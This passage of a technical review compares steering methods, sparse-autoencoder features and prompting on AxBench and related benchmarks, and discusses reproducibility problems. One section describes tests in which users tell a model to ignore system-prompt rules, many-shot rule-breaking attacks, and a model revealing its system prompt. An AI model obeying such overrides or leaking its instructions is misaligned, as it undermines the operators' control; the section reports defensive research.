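Prompt quality is harder to assess. Xu and colleagues say that the generated prompt's effectiveness depends heavily on its quality and on the task. They report only one prompting method, so its weak safety result could reflect a bad prompt or the model's failure to follow a good one. Testing several prompts on the same task would help distinguish these explanations.

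AxBench's combined score favours methods with few side effects, which helps prompting, but this doesn't explain prompting's lead over the mean difference. When Yang and colleagues measured the concept rating alone in SteerScope, prompting still added about three times as much of the concept as the mean difference did on Gemma 2 2B.

The published evidence shows that the task matters and that the combined score can't explain AxBench's ranking, but the evidence can't separate the effects of chat training and prompt quality. One could separate them by running the same prompts and CAA vectors on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and scoring all the outputs with both the classifier and the judge. EasyEdit2 already contains most of the code for this.

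### Whether prompting is a fair baseline

One could object that AxBench gives prompting an unfair advantage. Google put a great deal of effort into training Gemma to follow instructions, and prompts such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" rely on that training. The steering methods had to learn each concept from 144 examples, half of which didn't contain it. On this view, prompting does better in AxBench because far more training went into it.

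The scores fit the first part of this argument, since prompting's lead in the RePS experiments grows with model size. The table compares prompting with a RePS vector at the better of the layers tested.

| Model | Prompting | RePS vector | Prompting's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.698 | 0.756 | −0.058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.256 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.278 |

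The Gemma 3 tests used fewer concepts and allowed longer answers, so the rise in scores between the two families may not be due to size alone. Within each row, though, the test was the same for both methods.

But the objection doesn't justify leaving prompting out, because developers need to know if a vector does worse than a sentence anyone could write. Developers choosing between the two already have the chat model, so prompting it requires no extra training. Steering benefits from the chat model's training too, since a steered Gemma still relies on it to answer the user's request.

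Supporters of steering sometimes reply that it is cheaper to run. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, argues that this is usually unfounded and recommends always starting with a prompting baseline. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens of context, Wu estimates these extra costs:

| Method | Extra memory | Extra computation per new token |
|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt | About 2.5% | 0.06% |
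| Steering vector | About 0.02% | 0.0002% |

Wu probably underestimates the computation for prompts. The estimate uses key and value vectors of only 64 numbers each, while Llama 2 7B has 32 attention heads with 128 numbers apiece. With these larger vectors, Wu's formula gives about 1% for the same prompt, which is still small. The formula also leaves out the overhead of steering software. In a later version of EasySteer's speed test, steering a single layer reduced vLLM's throughput by 4% on long batches.

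The objection is stronger when the aim is to understand a model. Comparing a vector with a prompt reveals little about whether the vector represents a concept, because a vector that steers the model less well than a prompt may still represent it. A random vector, or one computed by another method, would be a more informative baseline for that question.

In AxBench's main test, users also never try to override the prompt, a situation in which prompts are weak. Wu and colleagues tested this in the RePS paper with 20 rules about things a model should avoid, such as including a telephone number. The system prompt stated the rule, and the user told the model to ignore it. Higher scores mean the model avoided the forbidden content while still writing a fluent, relevant answer.

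| Model | System prompt before the request | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The steering vector did much better than prompting on both models, and user instructions overrode the system prompt more easily in the larger one. The training that makes prompting such a strong baseline also makes it easier for the user to override the prompt. A steering vector's effect doesn't depend on which of two instructions the model chooses to follow.

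However, steering can be a weaker defence than prompting if the layer is badly chosen. On Gemma 2 2B, the vector beat the prompt at layer 10 but scored well below it at layer 20.

Changing where the prompt is placed can also help against some attacks. Wu and colleagues filled Gemma 3 12B's context with many examples of a model breaking the rule. A system prompt placed after the user's request worked about as well against this attack as the vector, and much better than one placed before the request. However, the model was prone to reveal the system prompt in its answer when the prompt came after the request.

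## One benchmark, two verdicts on sparse autoencoders

AxBench's best-known result is that steering with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) averaged 0.165 out of 2, far below prompting and LoRA. This was disappointing because an SAE learns its features without labelled examples, so a catalogue of them would be an easy source of steering vectors.

Two teams have since used AxBench's scoring to argue that SAEs steer better than AxBench's results suggested. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, kept AxBench's concepts but dropped the features that have little effect on the model's output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled the features, and their best scores came close to AxBench's LoRA result but remained below prompting. Both teams used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, as AxBench had.

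### AxBench's choice of features

Each AxBench concept is Neuronpedia's description of one SAE feature, so every concept came with a supposedly matching feature, which should have helped SAEs. But a language model writes these descriptions from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and a feature that is active on texts about schools won't necessarily make the steered model write about schools. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that weak labels may partly explain the low SAE score.

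AxBench also tests SAE-A, a variant that uses labelled examples to find the feature that best detects each concept, regardless of its Neuronpedia label. SAE-A averages 0.157 on the AxBench leaderboard, slightly less than the ordinary SAE method, so picking better detectors didn't improve steering.

### Filtering features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular tokens. To find output features, they give each feature an output score:

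1. They pass the feature's decoder column through the model's final normalisation and output matrix. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most directly.
2. They run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified.
3. They find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's predictions and calculate

*P* = (1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

where *r* is the token's rank, *p* is its probability and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is *P* with the feature amplified minus *P* without it. A score near 1 means that the feature can make the model almost certain to produce one of its tokens.

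One feature from layer 22 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 promotes the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw a" with a girl whose hair was a mess. A feature from layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an output score of almost zero. At medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher, and at high strength it kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

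Arad and colleagues found that features in the first half of the model mostly have high input scores, while those in the last third mostly have high output scores. Few features score high on both, so choosing features by what activates them can easily produce vectors that steer badly.

They then ran AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, with several thresholds for the output score.

| Features tested | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
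|---|---|---|
| All, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to AxBench's published score. But the new test gave higher scores even without the filter. Compared with the unfiltered features in the same test, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by only 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the total rise came from changes in the test.

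Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered score was higher because they sampled different instructions or because LLM judges are unstable. According to their appendix, they also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini, and drew each concept's instructions from one of three datasets, depending on whether the concept concerned text, mathematics or code.

They also averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench scores each answer first. Averaging first can raise the score but cannot lower it. For example, if all five answers are fluent and on topic but only one contains the concept, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.86. SAE features often fail to produce the concept, so this change could account for much of the gap.

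A second problem is that nobody tests a concept if its feature fails the filter. In the team's main experiments, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features, and 0.1 must remove more. The AxBench leaderboard lists the filtered SAE at 0.508, next to methods that had to attempt every concept. That score doesn't show how well the SAE steers towards the missing concepts. A fairer comparison would score the other methods on the same surviving concepts.

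### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with labels that people had written. Stack Exchange is a family of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". The labelling pipeline uses posts from 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and works as follows:

1. It runs the model on each post and records the share of tokens on which each SAE feature is active.
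2. It treats the feature as a detector. If the share exceeds a threshold, the feature predicts that the post has a given tag.
3. It compares the predictions with the real tags, tries 19 thresholds and keeps the best match score.
4. It discards tags with too few posts (the cut-off is 50) and features with an output score below 0.001.
5. It keeps the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

The match score is a modified F1, a standard measure that balances false alarms against misses:

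2*TP* / (2*TP* + *c* × *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of posts that the feature correctly matches to the tag, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of misses. Ordinary F1 has *c* = 1. Here

*c* = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

where π is the share of posts with the tag and π₀ is a constant that Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001. The factor *c* stops common tags from getting higher scores just because they are common. The low π₀ also makes false alarms expensive.

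For example, suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", which makes *c* about 10. At a low threshold, a feature finds 60 of them and wrongly flags 20 other posts. At a high threshold, it finds 40 and wrongly flags one. Ordinary F1 is higher at the low threshold (0.67 versus 0.57), but the modified version is higher at the high threshold (0.53 versus 0.33). Jørgensen and Hansen wanted this strictness because users often don't tag topics that a post mentions only in passing. A high threshold filters out such mentions and leaves posts that are mainly about baseball.

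The paper tuned its pipeline only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums tested whether it generalised. It reports a general improvement over AxBench's SAE scores, with scores on several forums about level with LoRA's. It presents the scores only in charts, so the remaining gap to prompting is hard to state exactly.

### What changed between the two tests

The new test differs from AxBench in many ways at once.

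| | AxBench | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Automatic descriptions from Neuronpedia | Stack Exchange tags |
| Features tested | One for every concept | The 50 best matches, after filtering |
| Operation | Addition | Clamping |
| SAEs | Less sparse | About 10 features active per token |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Strengths tried | 14 | 20 |
| Answers used to choose a strength | 5 per strength | 15 per strength |

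Most of these changes can't explain the higher scores. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen picked 100 features at random, kept their Neuronpedia labels and tested them by the new procedure, with clamping, the new layers and the new way of choosing a strength. The results were largely consistent with AxBench's, so these changes together don't make a bad feature good.

A different team changed several settings and still found that typical features with automatic labels steer poorly, so AxBench's original finding seems sound for the features it tested.

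### Did AxBench use one strength for every feature?

Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench's choice of steering strength differently. They write that AxBench used one value "across all features", and they present choosing a separate value for each feature as an improvement. If their account were right, the old SAE scores might be low simply because no single strength suits every feature.

But Wu and colleagues write in the AxBench paper that they chose the factor "independently for every concept". *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) also describes AxBench as selecting the best strength for each concept, and Arad and colleagues chose a strength per concept when they followed AxBench's set-up.

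The AxBench repository's instructions tell users to choose the best factor on an evaluation set and then run a separate command for the test set, but they don't specify whether each concept gets its own factor. The paper is explicit on this point, so the 2026 description is almost certainly a mistake.

The main difference is how many answers each study used to choose a strength. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20 answers at every strength and split them into four groups. They chose the strength on three groups, scored it on the fourth, rotated the groups and repeated the procedure with 10 different splits. This should find better strengths than using five answers, and it gives steadier scores. However, the same procedure didn't raise the random features' scores far above AxBench's results.

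The range of strengths tested can also matter. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strongly SAE features had to be amplified before they steered a 9-billion-parameter model. Only 2.7% of features at layer 20 needed more than the largest strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. If a search stopped at too low a strength, many late-layer features would wrongly appear useless.

### Clamping against addition

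Jørgensen and Hansen clamped the SAE feature and got better results, even though clamping had done about half as well as adding the feature in AxBench's own ablation. Adding averaged 0.165, clamping averaged 0.088, and a variant called minimum clamping averaged 0.090.

For most tokens, the two operations should be nearly the same. With an SAE, clamping sets the feature's activation *f*ₖ to a chosen value *c* and rebuilds the residual stream from the altered features. The SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so Jørgensen and Hansen add the missing part back. Everything except feature *k* then cancels, which leaves

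*h* → *h* + (*c* − *f*ₖ)*v*

where *v* is the feature's decoder column. On a token where the feature is inactive, *f*ₖ is 0 and clamping simply adds *cv*. If *c* is 300 and the feature already has an activation of 40, clamping adds 260*v* instead of 300*v*. Since a sparse feature is inactive on most tokens, clamping and addition at the same strength should usually produce similar text.

The formula therefore does little to explain why AxBench's score halved. The cause could be an implementation detail, such as the scale of the strengths or whether the code restores the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* doesn't restore it, so its experiment replaced the model's activations with an imperfect copy even before amplifying anything. A result for "clamping" or "addition" is hard to transfer to another codebase without these details.

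### Which features, and which concepts

That leaves the labels, the choice of features and the sparsity of the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen tested some of these separately:

- Replacing the sparse SAEs with less sparse ones made little difference. Earlier research had linked sparser SAEs to better steering.
- Removing the output-score filter lowered the scores only modestly.
- Using the pipeline's features with their old Neuronpedia labels still gave better results than random features with such labels, even without the output-score filter.

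The last comparison is the most informative because both groups had the same kind of label, so the pipeline must have found features that steer better. It did this without measuring the features' effect on the output, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen because a feature can correlate with a topic without causing the model to write about it.

The filter's small effect does not necessarily contradict Arad and colleagues, because the two teams used very different thresholds. Jørgensen and Hansen required an output score of only 0.001. At that threshold, the filter in the 2025 experiment raised the score by 27% at layer 20 and 7% at layer 31. The large gain at layer 20 appeared only at a threshold of 0.1.

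The pipeline's success is harder to reconcile with the failure of SAE-A, which also used labelled data to choose features. One likely reason is that their tasks differed. SAE-A had to supply a feature for every concept on a fixed list, including concepts that no single feature represents well, while the pipeline could search all the tags and features and keep the 50 best-matching pairs. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) reports the same difficulty in adapting AxBench, because the benchmark assumes a shared list of concepts and unsupervised methods discover their own.

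Even among well-matched features, those with the highest statistical scores may not steer best. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing only the top-scoring features was suboptimal across several methods and tasks. An SAE can split one concept into several similar features, and some lower-ranked ones may steer about as well.

The new concepts were also probably easier. Tags such as "China", "alcohol" and "dinosaur" are short and familiar, while an AxBench concept can be a phrase such as "terms related to apple trees". Prompting, which doesn't use SAE features, also scored higher with the new labels. Subject matter can affect scores too. In their RePS experiments, Wu and colleagues found significant differences between text, code and mathematics concepts.

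Jørgensen and Hansen argue that easier labels can't be the whole explanation. Prompting clearly beat SAE steering on the concept rating with Neuronpedia labels, but the gap mostly closed with the new labels. This is fairly good evidence, since both methods had the same labels and judge. However, the rating can't exceed 2. If prompting was already near the maximum, easier concepts could raise the SAE score more than the prompting score and narrow the gap, even if the features were no better.

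The comparison with LoRA is weaker because Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting and the random SAE features but took LoRA's score from the AxBench paper. That score, about 0.6 on Gemma 2 9B, comes from the old concepts at the old layers. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, so LoRA might well have too. The experiment shows only that well-chosen SAE features on easy concepts can match LoRA on harder ones.

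*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) handles a similar problem more carefully. It uses AxBench's concepts with different instructions and shorter answers, warns that its scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's, and runs both methods it compares under the new setup. Doing the same for SAEs would mean training LoRA, ReFT-r1 and the mean difference on the Stack Exchange tags, and reporting how many tags the pipeline can't match to a feature.

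### Side effects, the judge and Llama

SAE steering still trails prompting overall because it damages the rest of the answer. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. The judge gave the answer full marks for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0. An "alcohol" feature did better, scoring 1.5 when the model was asked how to say "good evening" in French and answered "Bonsoir" with a warning about drinking.

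The judge may also have been too strict. With a "cavalry" feature, the model explained that "the horse is ready to eat" means that the animal is hungry, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. With a "Spain" feature, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish and also got 0 for the concept. A higher concept rating would have raised the first answer's overall score to at least 1, but it would not have raised the second's, because that answer also got 0 for the instruction.

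In a small trial, Danish students gave some answers higher ratings than the judge model, GPT-4o mini, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge's ratings favoured one steering method over another. Their paper calls the judge GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4o mini in another, so anyone repeating the test would need to find out which model they used.

The result may also be specific to Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the pipeline on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a different set of SAEs and couldn't steer the model well. They don't identify the cause, which could be the model, the SAEs or settings tuned for Gemma.

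## What standard code has changed for reproducibility

Toolkits have made steering and editing experiments much easier to rerun, but independent checks of published numbers are still rare. Two services that the scoring code relies on will close within weeks.

### Rerunning an experiment

AxBench comes closest to providing everything others need to reproduce its work. Its repository includes the commands and configurations for the published experiments, training data that users can download instead of generating, and the notebook that produced all the results in the paper. But AxBench had no numbered releases by November 2025, so a paper that uses it has to specify the Git commit. The commit identifies a particular saved state of the repository.

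Xu and colleagues put the full settings for their EasyEdit2 experiments on GitHub. The paper gives the layers for CAA but not the steering strengths, so a reader needs the GitHub files to repeat the test. The training data are harder to rebuild from the paper because the team drew comments at random from the toxicity dataset and then modified them.

EasyEdit2 and EasySteer also ship ready-made steering vectors. Researchers who load one don't have to make any of the choices involved in computing it, such as the formula and the token position. EasySteer's examples cover eight areas, from safety to writing style, and include the data preparation and the expected behaviour.

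Sometimes a paper gives enough detail to rebuild its method but not the code and data needed to rerun its experiments. Xenos and colleagues give exact formulas for their steering vectors, which depend only on the layer and two other settings, but they promise to release their code and data only after the paper is accepted.

Rerunning the same code can give different scores because of random choices in training, generation and judging. Published error bars may not reflect this variation. SteerScope resampled the concepts 5,000 times to get 95% intervals for its trade-off plots. These intervals show how much a score depends on which concepts were in the test. They leave out variation from training seeds and from generating and judging the answers again, so a correct rerun could fall outside them.

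### Few checks of the original numbers

Few studies rerun a published steering method and compare the scores with the original ones. The toolkit papers mostly don't do this. EasyEdit2 and EasySteer report CAA results on other tasks, and AI Steerability 360's sycophancy example uses different settings from the original.

The closest thing to a replication comes from Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. They propose training a vector's strength together with its direction, so that nobody has to search for a strength afterwards. To test this, they reran two of the methods on AxBench's leaderboard. Wizwand's *Concept Steering on AXBENCH D_L20^G9B*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists the scores for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

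| Method | Original score | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.079 |
| RePS vector | 0.892 | 0.877 |

The listing cuts off the label on the RePS rerun, but the rerun appears to be the team's own. Both scores are within 2% of the originals, which is reassuring. However, Bao and colleagues used AxBench's data and scoring, so this is closer to rerunning an experiment than to reimplementing it independently.

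Even a gap this small can change a conclusion. With the new training scheme, the RePS vector scored 0.886, slightly worse than the published 0.892 and slightly better than the rerun's 0.877. Whether the scheme seems to help on this model therefore depends on which baseline score a reader uses, but it probably makes no difference.

Bao and colleagues copied most of their other baseline scores for the Gemma models from earlier papers. One of these scores, 0.546 for filtered SAE features, came from a test that used a different judge and covered only the features that passed the filter. A shared benchmark makes such copying tempting because all the scores use the same 0 to 2 scale.

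A more thorough example comes from knowledge editing, where a separate team repeated the experiments on AlphaEdit, a method designed to stop edits from disturbing other knowledge. The team reproduced the reported results on the original models, except that the fluency and consistency scores differed.

Users also report failed replications in GitHub issues. One user posted the code they used to average EasyEdit's reliability, generalisation, locality and portability scores. A maintainer replied that EasyEdit's metrics "have gone through several versions of iterations". The same model and edit could therefore get different scores from different versions of the toolkit.

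Other reports concern numerical precision. In June 2024, one user found that r-ROME stopped with an error because the code mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and another reported that MEMIT and a related method got stuck while solving a system of equations. Errors like these waste time but rarely lead to false results, because the user gets no score. A changed metric is more dangerous because it still produces a plausible score.

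### Shared code between toolkits

Agreement between two toolkits is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them contain the same code.

| Project | Code it uses | How it uses the code |
|---|---|---|
| EasyEdit | ROME | Reuses parts of the original repository |
| AxBench | pyvene | Runs its interventions through the library |
| EasyEdit2 | CAA, LM-Steer and AxBench | Includes parts of their source code |
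| EasySteer | pyreft and vLLM | Restructures pyreft's code and builds on vLLM |

Suppose each team that implements a method has a one in ten chance of making a serious mistake. If two teams work independently, both will make one only about one time in a hundred, and even then they will probably make different mistakes and get different results. So a result they agree on is probably right. But if the second team copies the first team's code, both versions will contain the same mistake one time in ten, and their results will agree whether or not the code is correct.

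EasyEdit2 reuses the original CAA code. If its CAA scores matched those from the original repository, that would show that Xu and colleagues had integrated the code correctly, but it would be much weaker evidence that the code itself was right. pyvene's replication of the causal tracing figure is more convincing because Wu and colleagues reimplemented the procedure.

Shared code also lets a correction reach many people. For example, one user's feedback led to a stronger fine-tuning baseline in EasyEdit, and anyone who updated the toolkit got it.

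How easily a correction spreads to other toolkits depends on whether they import the code or copy it. AxBench imports pyvene as a library, so users can get a pyvene fix by installing a newer version. EasyEdit2 has its own copy of the CAA code, so if someone fixed a bug in the CAA repository, EasyEdit2's maintainers would have to notice the fix and make the same change. The ROME correction needed a separate request to EasyEdit for the same reason.

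### One score, several tests

Later papers use AxBench widely, but often they take only its scoring rules:

- *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses a newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, as the judge. It reports the concept rating separately and treats the harmonic mean of the other two ratings as the cost of steering.
- Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, adapt only the concept rating. They use it to check whether a vector's effect matches a description of that effect.
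- *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applies all three ratings to the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning tasks from remembering to creating.

CAA scored 0.752 at the "understand" level in the Bloom experiment, while the mean difference averages 0.239 on AxBench's own leaderboard. Both tests use AxBench's scoring, but the scores aren't comparable because making an answer show understanding is a different task from making it mention apple trees. The higher score therefore doesn't show that CAA has improved.

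*The Mirage of Model Editing* used the editing toolkit EasyEdit for its experiments, and other researchers built CLMEEval, a benchmark for editing models that write code, on it. Outside papers that report results from the newer steering toolkits are harder to find.

### Which conclusions survive a change of setting

The most systematic test of CAA under different settings is a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025). Braun applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and also computed vectors from seven types of prompt for the same behaviours.

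The seven types gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type also tended to be easy with the others. For CAA on this model, the choice of behaviour seems to matter more than the wording of the training prompts.

Two packages could produce vectors with a low cosine similarity that still steer equally well, so a mismatch in direction doesn't prove that either package is wrong. This makes it harder to check one toolkit against another. A useful check would also compare the steered outputs.

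Braun found that a vector is likely to be reliable when the differences between the paired activations all point in roughly the same direction as the vector, and the positive and negative activations are well separated along it. A toolkit could measure both properties from the training data and warn the user before any steering.

Bao and colleagues' results give an example of a conclusion that doesn't hold up. They compared ordinary vectors, which act on every token, with vectors that act on only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. They used AxBench's usual instructions as short prompts and mathematics problems averaging about 1,000 tokens as long ones. All scores are out of 2.

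| Model | Prompt length | Prompting | Vector on every token | Vector on four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Short | 0.698 | 0.769 | 0.803 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Long | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Short | 1.075 | 0.886 | 0.905 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Long | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Short | 1.060 | 0.982 | 1.102 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Long | 1.47 | 0.90 | 1.08 |

On short prompts, the four-token vector beat the ordinary one on every model and beat prompting on two of the three. On long prompts, prompting did best on every model, and the four-token vector did worse than the ordinary one on both Gemma models. Testing only short prompts would have led to different conclusions on both comparisons.

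The ordinary vector also reduced accuracy on math problems far more than the four-token vector did. Gemma 2 2B solved 79% of the problems without steering, 50% with the four-token vector and under 6% with the ordinary one. AxBench's ratings don't measure correctness, so they might not reveal this difference.

The choice of steering strength can also change the result of a comparison. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) keeps the CAA method fixed and studies only how to select and validate its usable range. Xu and colleagues warn EasyEdit2's users that increasing the strength doesn't consistently improve results and that the effect can have several peaks, so a search over a few widely spaced strengths could easily miss the best one.

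### Software that changes after publication

A saved configuration keeps the user's settings the same, but the software that runs them can still change. An update to the transformers library silently broke many hooks, and IBM changed the default formula in its steering library.

EasySteer's speed test shows how much a version can matter. In a later version of the paper, Xu and colleagues describe the same GPU, model and dataset, but most of the speeds for vLLM and EasySteer are much higher. These are the speeds for long answers in batches, in tokens per second:

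| Package | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 4,308 | 7,563 |
| EasySteer | 3,619 | 7,074 |
| pyreft | 653 | 653 |
| repeng | 317 | 317 |

EasySteer's speed advantage over repeng doubled although repeng's speed hadn't changed. A newer version of vLLM is the most likely explanation, so anyone who cites a speedup needs to give the versions as well.

### AxBench's judge and the Perspective API

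Hosted services are a bigger problem, because users can't keep an old copy. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini, AxBench's judge, on 14 January 2027. It announced this in October 2026, the same month that SteerScope, which uses the same judge, came out. Two versions of GPT-4o will shut down on the same day, which affects anyone who wants to repeat the Dialz ratings. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for both models.

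EasyEdit2's safety score depends on the Perspective API, which remains active until 31 December 2026. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and won't help users move to another service. Researchers without existing access therefore can't reproduce the safety scores, even though the API is still active. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, draw lessons from the closure for the measurement tools that language-model research depends on.

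EasyEdit2's sentiment scores should last longer, because they come from a Hugging Face classifier that users can download and keep.

A classifier that replaced Perspective might put some of the same answers on the other side of EasyEdit2's toxicity cut-off, so the safety percentages could differ even if the steered text were identical. A rerun would have to score the unsteered model and every steering method with the new classifier, and compare only those results with one another.

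Rescoring AxBench's saved test answers with a new judge takes 7,500 ratings for one method at one layer, three for each answer. The old judge's ratings also helped determine the steering strengths, and repeating that step with the new judge brings the total to 210,000 ratings.

Until the shutdown, researchers can rate the same answers with the old and new judges and measure the difference. *MidSteer* (2026) made a similar comparison for a method that makes a model switch from one concept to another, such as from horses to motorcycles. It scored the outputs first with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and then, using the same prompt, with GPT-4o mini. The two sets of scores agreed, so the findings didn't depend on which of the two judges was used.

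An open-weight judge such as Llama avoids the shutdown problem because anyone can store a copy. Xenos and colleagues used one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to score AxBench concepts. The judge may still be biased, but later researchers can measure the same bias.

AxBench and EasySteer also rely on Neuronpedia for SAE features. Anyone planning a rerun should save the feature vectors, their descriptions, and the maximum activations that AxBench uses to set steering strength.

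### What a steering paper should report

Most of these failures involved a detail that a paper left out or that changed after publication. For somebody else to rerun a steering result, the paper or its repository needs at least the following:

- **Software:** the commit or version of the toolkit, the versions of transformers, PyTorch and any serving engine, and the numerical precision.
- **Model and prompt format:** the exact model name, including whether it is a base or chat version, the chat template, the system prompt and any start token. Bao and colleagues, for example, used Qwen's default system prompt, while Gemma 2 doesn't support one.
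- **Training data:** the actual texts, in order, after any sampling or editing.
- **Vector:** the file itself, plus the formula, the token position and whether the code subtracts a mean. The file lets others test the steering even if they can't reproduce the computation.
- **Application:** the layer and whether the code changes its input or output, the tokens, the operation, the strength and whether the code rescales the vector.
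- **Tuning:** every strength and layer tried, the data used to choose between them, and whether each concept had its own setting.
- **Scoring:** the judge's exact version, prompts and temperature, the answer length, and the order in which the code averages the ratings.
- **Baselines:** which scores come from new runs and which come from other papers.
- **Randomness:** the seeds, and how much the scores vary when the whole experiment is repeated.
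- **Outputs:** all the generated answers with their ratings, including those used for tuning, so that others can score them again after the original judge has gone.
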